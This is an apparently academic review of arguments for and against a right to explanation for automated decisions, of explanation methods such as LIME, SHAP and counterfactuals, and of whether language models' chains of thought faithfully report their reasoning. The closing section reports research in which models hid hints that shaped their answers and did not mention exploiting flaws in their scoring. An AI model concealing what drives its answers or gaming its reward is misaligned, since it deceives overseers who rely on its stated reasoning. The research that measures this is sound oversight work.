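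This is a strong case against requiring explanations everywhere in medicine. But a good record shows only that a system does well at the task it was tested on. Researchers once trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. That was true in the hospital records, because doctors had sent the patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger. Testing it on more records of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, since the prediction was correct for those records.

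London replies that the network in this example was right about the risk of death under normal care, and that hospitals should use a system only for the exact task for which trials have validated it. A trial that used the network to choose which patients to send home might well have exposed the danger. But a doctor who learned that the network predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma could see the danger before any trial put patients at risk.

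The comparison with drugs is weaker outside medicine. A patient and a doctor usually want the same result, so an effective drug serves both, but an accurate credit model serves the bank and may do nothing for a rejected applicant. The bank also has poorer evidence of accuracy than a drug trial provides, because it learns whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the applicants it refused would have. Finally, the bank can be asked to give reasons for the goal and data it chose for its system, whereas nobody chose how aspirin works.

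### Trust in reliable processes

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory, computational reliabilism, of why doctors can be justified in believing an opaque system's outputs. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. On this view, a doctor can be justified in believing that a system's recommended dose of chemotherapy is right because the system is reliable.

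A high test score is not enough to make a system reliable in this sense. According to Buijsman, reliability under the theory also depends on formal checks on the program, the competence of experts and the standards of the research community. A system that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might score well on a test and still count as unreliable, because expert knowledge suggests that facial structure is a poor guide to criminality.

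Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot solve the problem of opacity. Suppose an opaque system, A, classifies moles as cancerous or harmless, and a second program, P, describes how A does this in terms of the moles' size, shape and colour. P may have left out variables that matter, so a doctor needs some reason to believe P, even if its description can make A seem transparent. A third program to explain P would raise the same question. Durán and Jongsma conclude that the opacity has only moved from A to P.

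Their own theory suggests a way to avoid this regress. If A's good record can justify the doctor in believing A, then P's good record of predicting how A responds to different moles can justify the doctor in believing P. Researchers can test whether any explanation method has such a record. An interpretable model also avoids the regress, because it is simple enough for a person to follow from inputs to output without a second program to describe it.

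Durán and Jongsma hold that even when a system is reliable, justified belief in its result is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. Doctors must still deliberate about which action is desirable. For example, a patient might reasonably refuse a treatment that a reliable system correctly predicts will work.

### Other routes to the same benefits

In Buijsman's summary, Krishnan (2020) argues that three benefits people hope to get from explanations are available without them. The first is justification for the people who rely on a system, which Krishnan thinks a reliable process already provides. The second is protection against discrimination. Statistics on a system's decisions can show that it treats one group worse than another, and engineers can correct many such biases without interpreting the model. The third is help for overseers who must combine the system's output with their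 own judgement. Krishnan suggests that they need to know only which features the system took into account.

The point about discrimination is largely right, although investigators need more than statistics on the decisions. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and ends up refusing Black patients four times as often as white patients. The white patients might be sicker, or the hospital might be failing to recognise illness in Black patients. Investigators could find out by checking how many of the refused patients in each group were seriously ill. They would need good medical records but would not need to know how a network computed its scores. Statistics are much less help to one person who suspects discrimination, or to a group too small to show a pattern.

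Krishnan's answer for overseers covers only the easier cases. The loan officer who knows about an applicant's pending house sale could learn from a list of features whether the network had data about the sale, but not whether it gave the sale enough weight. Buijsman adds that, in experiments, showing people how important each feature was has done little to improve their decisions.

### Accurate systems and accurate decisions

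Buijsman's main objection to all these arguments is that a system's accuracy is not the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. Some simple arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. For a yes-or-no decision, let *a* be the share of cases the system gets right, *f* the share of its right answers that the overseer follows, and *d* the share of its wrong answers that the overseer rejects. The share of correct final decisions is then

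(a × f) + ((1 − a) × d)

Suppose the system is right in 90% of cases, and the overseer follows 80% of its right answers and rejects 40% of its wrong ones. The final decisions are correct in (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.4) = 76% of cases. If the overseer alone would have been right 80% of the time, adding the more accurate system makes the decisions worse. Buijsman cites experiments where people ignored good advice from AI systems and others where they followed bad advice.

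A defender of accuracy could reply that the institution should remove the overseer and get the full 90%. That would work for some decisions, but it would also remove the person best placed to notice a mistake. Mistakes are also harder to correct if nobody knows what caused them. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. That error is easy to diagnose from the moon's shape and colour, but many errors are subtler. A person who accepts all the facts in their file also can't dispute the reasoning unless someone can say what it was.

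This is an argument for explanations only if they help overseers and engineers, and Buijsman admits that the evidence for this is limited. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these difficulties, people who care only about results have no grounds to object to it.

### Whether people explain themselves any better

Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. They review evidence that people are often unaware of their own biases and that the reasons they give can hide their real motives. Judges are affected by prejudicial publicity much as jurors are, even when they do their best to be impartial. Appeal courts seldom review a trial judge's decision about whether to believe a witness.

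Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they object to demands to see a system's inner workings, especially where institutions would have to give up a better system to meet them. Saving money for a house is a good explanation for staying at home on a Saturday night, and nobody asks for an account of the person's neurons. They argue that explanations of automated decisions should work at the same level. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that they would have qualified for the cheapest premium if no more than 10% of their driving had been at night.

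They also consider several reasons for being stricter with machines. One is that a single algorithm may judge millions of people. They reply that a supreme court may too, and they think the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who or what decides. Another is that members of human committees have to justify their views to one another, but people often accept poor justifications. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person said they had to make copies, although this told them nothing new.

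Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that a double standard is sometimes right, and they specify two kinds of situations in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. Other philosophers point out that giving a reason often changes what a person does next. A manager who tells a rejected candidate that the job required experience with budgets has some reason to apply the same test to the next candidate, and colleagues can complain if the manager does not. When a separate program describes why a network rejected someone, the description does not make the network act consistently with it.

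People also have long experience of how other people go wrong. A bank knows that loan officers get tired and may favour applicants who resemble them, and it can guard against this. It knows much less about what might mislead its network. These differences justify asking that an explanation of a network correctly predict how it will treat similar cases, which is more than people usually ask of each other, but they do not justify a demand to inspect every weight.

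Even if Zerilli and colleagues are right that people and neural networks should meet the same standard for explaining their decisions, institutions could achieve this by requiring more explanation from people, such as hiring committees that never reveal their criteria.

### Denials of the right

Explanations may be worth having even if nobody has a right to them. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees with Vredenburgh that a right exists only if its benefits justify the burden of providing it, but doubts that a right to explanation meets this condition. For Taylor, a useful explanation identifies something that made a difference to the decision, at a level of detail that suits the person's purpose. Someone refused a mortgage could plan a better application just by learning that their short loan history made the difference. To judge whether the refusal was fair,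 they would also need to know why loan history counts, since a long history might indicate responsible borrowing or only wealth.

Taylor raises three problems. First, it is unclear whether anyone can reliably find out what made the difference in a complex system. Second, judging fairness sometimes requires a reason in the sense of a motive or justification, and asking an automated system for one may make no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained. *An Uninterpretable Right*, a paper on European law, similarly argues that legal and machine reasoning are so different that rights to explanation give people misleading reassurance. Taylor's third problem is the burden on banks, hospitals, schools and governments, which would have to reveal far more about how they decide than anyone has demanded of actuaries or bank managers.

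The second problem is less serious if people ask the bank, rather than its network, for a reason. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect its owner's reasons, but notes that companies often keep those secret too. However, the law can do something about secrecy, but not about complexity. In some cases the bank will have had no reason, because the network picked up the link with loan history by itself during training. Even then, the bank can say whether it thinks the link is a fair basis for refusing people, and stop using it if not.

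Taylor recommends judging systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or makes sentencing more racist, that is reason enough to act, whatever goes on inside it. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well this would protect fairness and autonomy. An audit of outcomes could show that a bank refuses too many people from poor areas, but one of those people could not learn from it that the bank had confused their file with a neighbour's.

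In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on the idea that states must justify their power in terms citizens can accept, and a right to a general explanation of a whole system. They argue that such rights are unnecessary, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to get what people want from them. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions elsewhere in social and scientific policy.

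Karlan and Kugelberg grant that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. Their rarity is hard to measure, because mistakes that only an explanation would reveal stay hidden without one. A right can also be worth having for rare cases if the harm is serious and nobody knows in advance who will suffer it. For example, few people would abolish the right to appeal a criminal conviction, even though most convictions survive appeal. Karlan and Kugelberg's argument is more convincing where little is at stake, or where an audit would find the same mistakes for less money.

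In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz challenge Vredenburgh's claim that the interest in informed self-advocacy supports a right to explanation. They argue that an explanation serves this interest only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it independently). In their view, these two requirements conflict with accuracy wherever decision-makers must discover the correct criteria instead of setting them in advance.

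If an editor choosing first novels published a checklist and stuck to it, rejected authors could check the decision for themselves, but the editor would have to turn down an excellent book of a kind the checklist did not foresee. An editor who stays open to new kinds of merit will choose better books, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether the stated reason for a rejection was the real one. Cordasco and Véliz see a similar trade-off in AI systems. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to explanation, because detailed explanations would systematically make decisions worse. Institutions may still owe people such explanations for the sake of legality, fairness or trust.

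The scope of this argument depends on how many decisions are like the editor's. A benefits agency mostly applies criteria that the law has already fixed, so it has little to discover. A lender has a fixed goal, repayment, but must discover what predicts it. Once the lender finds a stable pattern, it can publish it for others to test, which is roughly what Vaassen asks of GOV-1. The conflict is sharpest where the criteria keep changing. Vredenburgh accepts rougher explanations in some cases where detailed ones are unavailable, so the disagreement is partly about how much a right to explanation would have to guarantee.

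### Justification instead of explanation

Babic and colleagues think the debate has confused two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is what counts in favour of the action. In their example, a man gives blood because he fears he has an infectious disease and knows the blood service will test for it. This motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting other patients at risk.

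Babic and colleagues argue that explanations of AI decisions are supposed to provide motivating reasons but don't, and that institutions can give normative reasons without looking inside the system. Similarly, an appeal judge assesses whether the trial court's stated reasons are sound without trying to find out what the trial judge was thinking. Babic and colleagues also point to paracetamol, which people trust because of clinical trials and regulators although nobody fully understands how it works.

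Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. They think the hospital should defend his place by citing factors such as his need, the chance of a successful transplant and the years of life he could expect to gain, and that it might rule out any use of race or religion. Suppose all 50 white patients are in their fifties and in poor health, all 50 Black patients are in their twenties and in good health, and the algorithm puts every white patient first. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this ranking, although they discuss whether a fair lottery with the same result might be acceptable. They want people, not programs, to do this moral reasoning. They think people affected by automated decisions, including jobseekers, need a right to justification, not a right to explanation.

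An institution that is asked to justify a decision has to make a claim that others can dispute. However, it may need to know what caused the decision before it can justify it honestly. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent and otherwise fair kidney algorithm that cuts the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car by a tenth, to show that people can understand a system and still not trust it. But the example also shows why understanding matters. If the algorithm were opaque, the hospital could defend it sincerely, and probably nobody would find the flaw in the outcomes unless they had recorded what cars the patients drove.

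The comparison with appeals has a similar gap. Babic and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an appeal judge would care about the real cause of a ruling if there were evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe. Appeal courts can usually ignore judges' motives because bribery is rare and other institutions look for it. Nobody yet has comparable grounds for assuming that networks seldom rely on bad reasons.

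### Explaining the decision and not the model

Buijsman proposes that institutions should be able to explain their decisions even if they cannot explain the systems that helped to make them. This rules out many uses of opaque AI in which the system's output is much the same as the final decision and a person only checks it. But an opaque system may do other jobs, and Buijsman gives three examples:

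- A system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty. Doctors make the diagnosis from the test results, which they can explain without mentioning the system.
- In a breast cancer screening trial in Sweden, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either found signs of cancer, the patient went for further tests.
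- A health insurer lets a system pay claims that score above a threshold. An employee examines every other claim without help from AI and can explain any refusal.

The last design is clever because people rarely need an explanation for getting what they asked for. But the employee knows that the system did not approve the claim, and this may count against the claim even if the insurer presents it only as a complicated case. The sepsis design also leaves the system some unexplained influence, since doctors may never order a test that the system fails to suggest. Buijsman's proposal assumes that doctors stay skilled enough to notice such an omission.

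### One hiring decision

Suppose a hospital advertises an administrative job and 300 people apply. A neural network trained on the records of past employees ranks the applicants, and a recruiter interviews the top ten. One applicant, who took two years off work to care for a parent, ranks 40th and asks why.

On Babic and colleagues' view, the hospital should say why the result was acceptable. It might show that high scorers tend to do the job well, that the network does not reject any group unfairly, and that all ten people it interviewed had managed larger budgets than this applicant. All this could be true even if the network had marked the applicant down for the two-year gap. The applicant might then spend years gaining budget experience and be rejected again, and other carers would keep losing interviews for a reason the hospital had never considered.

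The hospital could check by running the application through the network again without the gap. If the applicant rose from 40th to 6th, the hospital would have to justify the penalty or remove it. It would not need a full account of the network to do this, but it would need the counterfactual explanation that the check provided, because otherwise it would not know what it had to justify. Its evidence that high scorers do well is also incomplete, because it has never seen how the people it rejected would have done the job.

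Buijsman would object to the ranking because it nearly determines who gets an interview. The insurer's design would not solve this, because interviewing one applicant takes a place from another, while paying one claim does not stop another from being paid. If the network filled six of the ten interview slots, the recruiter could explain the choice of the other four but could not tell the applicant why those six were chosen. The sepsis design would work better. The network could flag what an application leaves unclear, such as whether the person has used accounting software, and the recruiter could then ask about it or set a short test. The recruiter would choose whom to interview based on the applications and the answers, and could tell each rejected applicant where they had fallen short.

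However, the recruiter would have to read all 300 applications. At five minutes each, that is 25 hours of work, which the hospital may have bought the network to avoid. The hospital could instead keep the ranking and rerun an application with changes for any applicant who asked, as with the two-year gap. The applicant would get a quick answer, but it would be only as good as the method of changing the inputs.

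## Tests of whether explanation methods tell the truth about a model

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. The simplest method is to rerun an application with one entry changed. More elaborate methods also change the inputs and record the outputs, so a bank can use them on a network whose internals it cannot inspect. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, found more than 100 explanation methods in thirty recent surveys, but fewer than a tenth of the methods appeared in ten or more. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods are among those few, and they can give the same person very different advice.

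### Three explanations of one refused loan

Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant's income is at least 40 and their debt is at most 10, both in thousands. One applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 15, so the bank refuses. This rule is useful for testing explanation methods because it is short enough that anyone can check a method's advice to the applicant against it.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one for cases close to the applicant's. The software follows four steps:

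1. Make many copies of the application with small random changes.
2. Run each copy through the model and record the output.
3. Count the copies closest to the original more heavily.
4. Fit a formula that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

The weights are the explanation. A positive weight on income, for example, means that copies with more income tended to get a higher output.

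If the copies differ from the application by at most 5 in each input, their incomes run from 25 to 35. None reaches 40, so the bank's rule refuses them all, and the fitted formula gives both income and debt a weight of zero. The applicant would conclude that neither matters, and might give up or suspect some hidden reason. The formula is perfectly accurate within this range, since no change that small would help, but the applicant needs to know about larger changes.

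A wider range gives a different answer. If incomes range from 15 to 45 and debts from 0 to 30, with every combination equally likely and given equal weight, the rule approves one copy in 18. The best formula adds about 0.009 to the output for each extra thousand of income and subtracts about 0.007 for each extra thousand of debt. The applicant would now know to raise income and reduce debt, but not by how much. For an income of 40 and a debt of 10, the formula gives about 0.19, while the real rule gives 1.

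SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. The software compares the applicant with a baseline, either one reference case or an average over many. It switches the inputs one at a time from the baseline's values to the applicant's and notes how much the output changes at each switch. An input's share is its average change over all the orders in which the switches could happen:

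φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here φⱼ is the share of input j, and p is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the other inputs have the baseline's values. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

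Suppose the baseline is an approved customer with an income of 50 and a debt of 5. If income switches to the applicant's value first, the output drops from 1 to 0 and stays there when debt switches, so income gets −1 and debt gets 0. If debt switches first, debt gets −1 and income gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, each gets −0.5. The applicant might think the two problems are equal and start with the easier one, perhaps by paying off 5 of the debt. The bank would refuse again, because the income is still too low.

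For a refused applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 20, every switch leaves the output at 0, so both shares are 0 even though the applicant fails both of the bank's conditions. Averaging over the two baselines would make each share −0.25. These numbers are calculated correctly, but they measure how the applicant's result differs from a chosen baseline, not what the applicant should change.

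A counterfactual method searches for the smallest change in the inputs that would reverse the decision. Here it finds an income of 40 and a debt of 10, so the applicant would know that earning 10 more and owing 5 less would get the loan. This is the best advice of the three, but the search is harder in realistic cases. Sovrano and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on how the software measures the size of a change and which inputs it assumes can change independently. If the bank also accepted applicants with a guarantor, someone would have to decide whether finding a guarantor is a smaller change than earning another 10,000. Raising income might also raise debt, if the applicant had to borrow for a car to get to a better-paid job.

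### Limits on feature attribution

The trouble with the Shapley values extends beyond this loan rule. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the inputs do not interact, each gets the share it would get alone. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the case being explained.

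Suppose a model's only input is income, and it gives an applicant a score of 0.6 when the average baseline score is 0.4. Completeness requires the method to give income a share of +0.2, the difference between the two scores, whether slightly more income would raise the applicant's score or lower it. With more inputs, a flexible model can still behave in any way near the applicant and make up the difference elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model has both.

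It follows that two models can give an applicant the same attribution even though more income helps in one and hurts in the other. Suppose somebody uses the attribution to judge whether more income would help. Their sensitivity is the chance of saying yes when it would, and their specificity is the chance of saying no when it would not. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering yes has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. So without further assumptions, nobody can guarantee that judgements based on the attribution are better than guesses.

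The theorem assumes that the inputs can vary more or less continuously, that the baseline includes cases some way from the applicant's, and that the models under consideration are flexible. Neural networks usually meet the last condition, but linear models do not. The theorem also concerns the worst case among all such models, so attributions for a particular trained network might be more reliable. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case for a family of very simple curves, and even there the sign of the attribution was misleading at least a quarter of the time.

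They then tested real networks, training ten on each of five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. For twenty cases per dataset, they moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the network's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every comparison. LIME and methods based on the network's slope sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no better than guessing on images. The researchers could not tell in advance which method would work.

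People have already relied on the inference that failed for the loan applicant's two zeros. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry criteria had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit.

This evidence seems to conflict with the ratings by Sovrano and colleagues, who gave exact Shapley values 5 out of 5 both for leaving out inputs that made no difference and for including those that did. LIME got a 2. But these scores are relative judgements from the literature, made by revising initial estimates from ChatGPT without running a new test. Exact Shapley values may well be the best available way to divide up an output relative to a baseline. But Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether people can use them to predict what happens when an input changes, which is what an applicant planning a second attempt needs to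 know.

An alternative is to run the model many times. An investigator might want to know whether any of ten inputs matters, meaning that a 5% change in it moves the output by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A bank could easily do that with a small credit model. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method would not work on every pixel of a scan.

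*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem beyond attribution. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave. If people assume only that a model's output changes smoothly, neither its slope nor a counterfactual is informative. If they assume only that the model is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, SHAP is uninformative. So are anchors, which are rules such as "income below 40" that nearly always fix the decision for similar cases. In the loan example, the counterfactual establishes the result for an income of 40 and a debt of 10, but not for an income of 45 and a debt of 8 unless the applicant also assumes that more income and less debt never hurt an application. The methods become informative for simpler models, such as trees with few levels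 or functions without steep slopes and sharp bends.

Correlated inputs add another difficulty. If salary and total income nearly always rise and fall together, one network may rely on salary and an equally accurate one on total income. Retraining could turn the bank's network from one into the other, so the bank could tell an applicant in January that salary mattered most and in February that total income did, although neither the applicant's finances nor the network's accuracy had changed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking of them can at once match each model, stay the same across equally good models, and put every pair of inputs in order.

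Explanation methods can also disagree about the same model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared six popular attribution methods. They often differed over which inputs mattered most, and sometimes over whether an input had counted for or against someone. The data scientists interviewed for the study had no principled way to choose between the methods. Institutions can also manipulate explanations to suit themselves.

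*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that each explanation come with a plain statement of what people may and may not conclude from it. For example, the flat surrogate might carry a note that it covers changes of up to 5 and should not be used for larger ones. This note would have kept the applicant from making a mistake, but it would not have told them what to do.

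### Checks on explanations of images

For images, an explanation is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that a method rates as important. A radiologist who sees the edge of a tumour highlighted on a scan might conclude that the network relied on the right part of the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed its learning. A map that depends on that learning should change completely.

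Some explanation maps changed when researchers randomised the network's upper layers, but those from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation changed little. These maps still looked sensible because they traced the edges of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without recognising anything. The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that there was no real link between image and label to learn, and some maps again looked much the same.

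A method that fails these checks cannot explain what a network has learned, but a method that passes may still be wrong, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. For example, maps based on the plain slope of the output passed the checks, but in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on images, slopes did no better than guessing.

### Showing that a decision was wrong

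A refused applicant may want to overturn the decision instead of adapting to it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, asked whether counterfactuals, LIME or anchors can show that a decision was wrong by the institution's own standard. Suppose a bank wants to lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above some threshold. For an applicant with inputs x, the correct decision is to lend if

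p(x) > τ

where p(x) is the true chance that someone with those inputs repays and τ is the threshold. The bank's model only estimates p(x), so it can get the decision wrong.

An explanation is evidence of a mistake only if it conflicts with something people have reason to expect. For example, they may expect a bank to treat nearly identical applicants alike, but a counterfactual can reveal two whom it treats differently. They may expect that asking for a larger loan never helps, but LIME can give the loan amount a positive weight toward approval. They may also expect certain facts to be enough for approval, but an anchor can show that the model refuses applicants for whom those facts are true.

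Freiesleben and colleagues proved that even if the expectation is correct, each of these conflicts shows only that the model makes an error on the applicant or someone similar. Suppose the bank lends to someone with an income of 40 and refuses someone identical with an income of 39.9. If it should have treated them alike, one of the decisions was wrong, but that may have been the approval. A conflict with LIME is even weaker evidence that the refusal was wrong, because the model may have misjudged a probability without making any wrong decision. Nearly every model makes errors somewhere, so such a conflict would give the bank little reason to reverse its decision.

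They propose three better kinds of evidence. One is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same process, all about equally accurate, and 30 of them would approve the applicant. At least 30 of the models are wrong, whichever decision is right. A bank that picked one of them at random therefore had at least a 30% chance of misjudging this applicant. In general, the minimum risk is the smaller of the share of models that approve and the share that refuse, provided that the applicant's data are correct.

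A false entry in the file is another kind of evidence, but to use it, applicants need to see their data and test corrections on the model. Suppose 6 of the loan applicant's debt of 15 belongs to somebody with the same name. The true debt of 9 meets the bank's condition, but a test with the corrected figure would still result in a refusal because of the applicant's income. The applicant would learn that the file was wrong and that the mistake had not changed the outcome.

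Applicants can also offer facts that the model has no input for, such as the pending house sale that the loan officer knew about, but they then have to persuade a person.

Much of this evidence is not explanation in the usual sense. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly argues that a model's uncertainty about someone does not explain its decision but can help that person argue against it. To provide such evidence, the bank would have to train many models and answer everyone who sent in new facts. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a bank that cannot support such challenges should perhaps not automate the decision.

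Their result covers only mistakes by the bank's own standard, and they set aside complaints that the standard is unfair. Explanations can be very useful for such complaints. When the hospital in the hiring example reran an application without its two-year gap, it learned that it was penalising someone for having cared for a parent. The applicant could object to that even if the gap did predict worse performance. So a counterfactual can give people good grounds to dispute a criterion even when it gives them almost none to dispute the prediction's accuracy.

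### Models that people can read

The bank in the loan example could have avoided all these difficulties by printing its rule. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for using interpretable models, such as this rule, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019).

Rudin first argues that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) adds that someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, not the model itself.

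This argument holds for any surrogate that replaces a whole network with something shorter, but an explanation of one decision can be exact. The bank can check the loan applicant's counterfactual by entering an income of 40 and a debt of 10 into the model itself. The argument is therefore weaker against counterfactuals, which are more often incomplete than false.

Rudin also argues that institutions seldom lose accuracy by using simple models, at least when the data consist of meaningful entries such as age, income or past offences. One example is COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, which can draw on more than a hundred items of information. Rudin and colleagues used Florida court data to produce a model of three short rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three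 prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

However, both models were right only about two times in three. Complexity added little where the outcome was hard to predict from the available data, so the comparison is weaker evidence about tasks that complex models do very well. The rules also show that a model can be easy to read and still be objectionable. Many people would think it unfair to predict an arrest because someone is a 19-year-old man, but they can see the rule and object to it.

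In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) returned to the pneumonia records in which patients with asthma seemed to be at low risk. They built a model that has a separate curve or chart for each input and for some pairs of inputs, and adds up their values. Doctors could look at the chart for asthma, see the mistaken pattern and remove it. The model predicted deaths at least as well as a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to follow.

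There is good reason to expect more such cases. Freiesleben and colleagues explain that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and that an institution may choose among them for other qualities, such as interpretability. One of these models may be simple, although nothing guarantees it. A bank can find out only by trying to build a simple model, and until it tries, it has no evidence that it needs an opaque one.

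The argument for interpretable models is weaker for images, sound and text. A single pixel or word means little, so a short rule about pixels would be very poor at finding tumours, and no interpretable model comes close to doing what large language models can do. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the beak of a known bird. A person can see which parts the network matched, but may still not know why it rated them as similar.

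So the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often small or absent for loan files and benefit claims, and large for open-ended work with language. For tasks in between, institutions should measure it. If an opaque model were one percentage point more accurate, it would make 100 fewer mistakes in 10,000 decisions. That might justify using it in cancer screening, but less so in lending if applicants could catch more than 100 mistakes by reading a simpler model. The theoretical results also favour Rudin. Günther and colleagues found that explanation methods become informative as models become simpler, but people have less need for these methods when the model is simple.

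### Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

A language model can describe its own decision in fluent prose. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. If a bank used such a model to assess loans, the loan officer could read a page of apparent reasons for each refusal. But the text may have played no part in the answer, as with the reasons that INACIA writes for judges.

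Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by planting an influence on the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test in which models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would have mentioned it. The test used six kinds of hint, and the rate at which models disclosed the hints they had used was often below 20%.

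*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), which reviews this and similar work, adds that training models to get answers right increased disclosure at first, but the gains soon levelled off. Models that had learned to exploit flaws in their scoring also tended not to mention it. The review reports the conclusion that reading a chain of thought can catch bad behaviour but cannot rule it out. In a loan decision, an applicant's name or postcode could influence the model as the hint did. A chain of thought that discussed only income and debt would not prove that the name had no effect.

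The test may make written reasoning look less faithful than it is, because a model can follow a simple hint without working anything out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found chains of thought tend to be faithful when a model needs them to reach the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this on eleven models by hiding the hint behind a task, such as multiplying large numbers or solving a logic puzzle. The models tended to write out how they had decoded the hint, even when they could have decoded it without writing out the steps. Nobody had told them to conceal it, though, and a model under pressure to hide something might behave differently.

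Other researchers alter the reasoning itself. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes inserting errors into a chain of thought and checking whether the rest of the model's work follows them. If the errors do not affect the answer, the answer did not depend on the written steps. How much it depended on them varied with the difficulty of the task. This is a problem for explaining many decisions about people, because a model may need to write out its steps to solve a long calculation, but it can probably form an impression of a job application without writing anything.

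Measurements inside models support the same conclusion. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin applied probes before a model had written any of its reasoning. The probes predicted whether the model would use a hint, and they were as accurate as another language model that had read the whole chain of thought. In such cases, much of the evidence about what will influence the answer exists before the explanation begins. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after their answer is settled.

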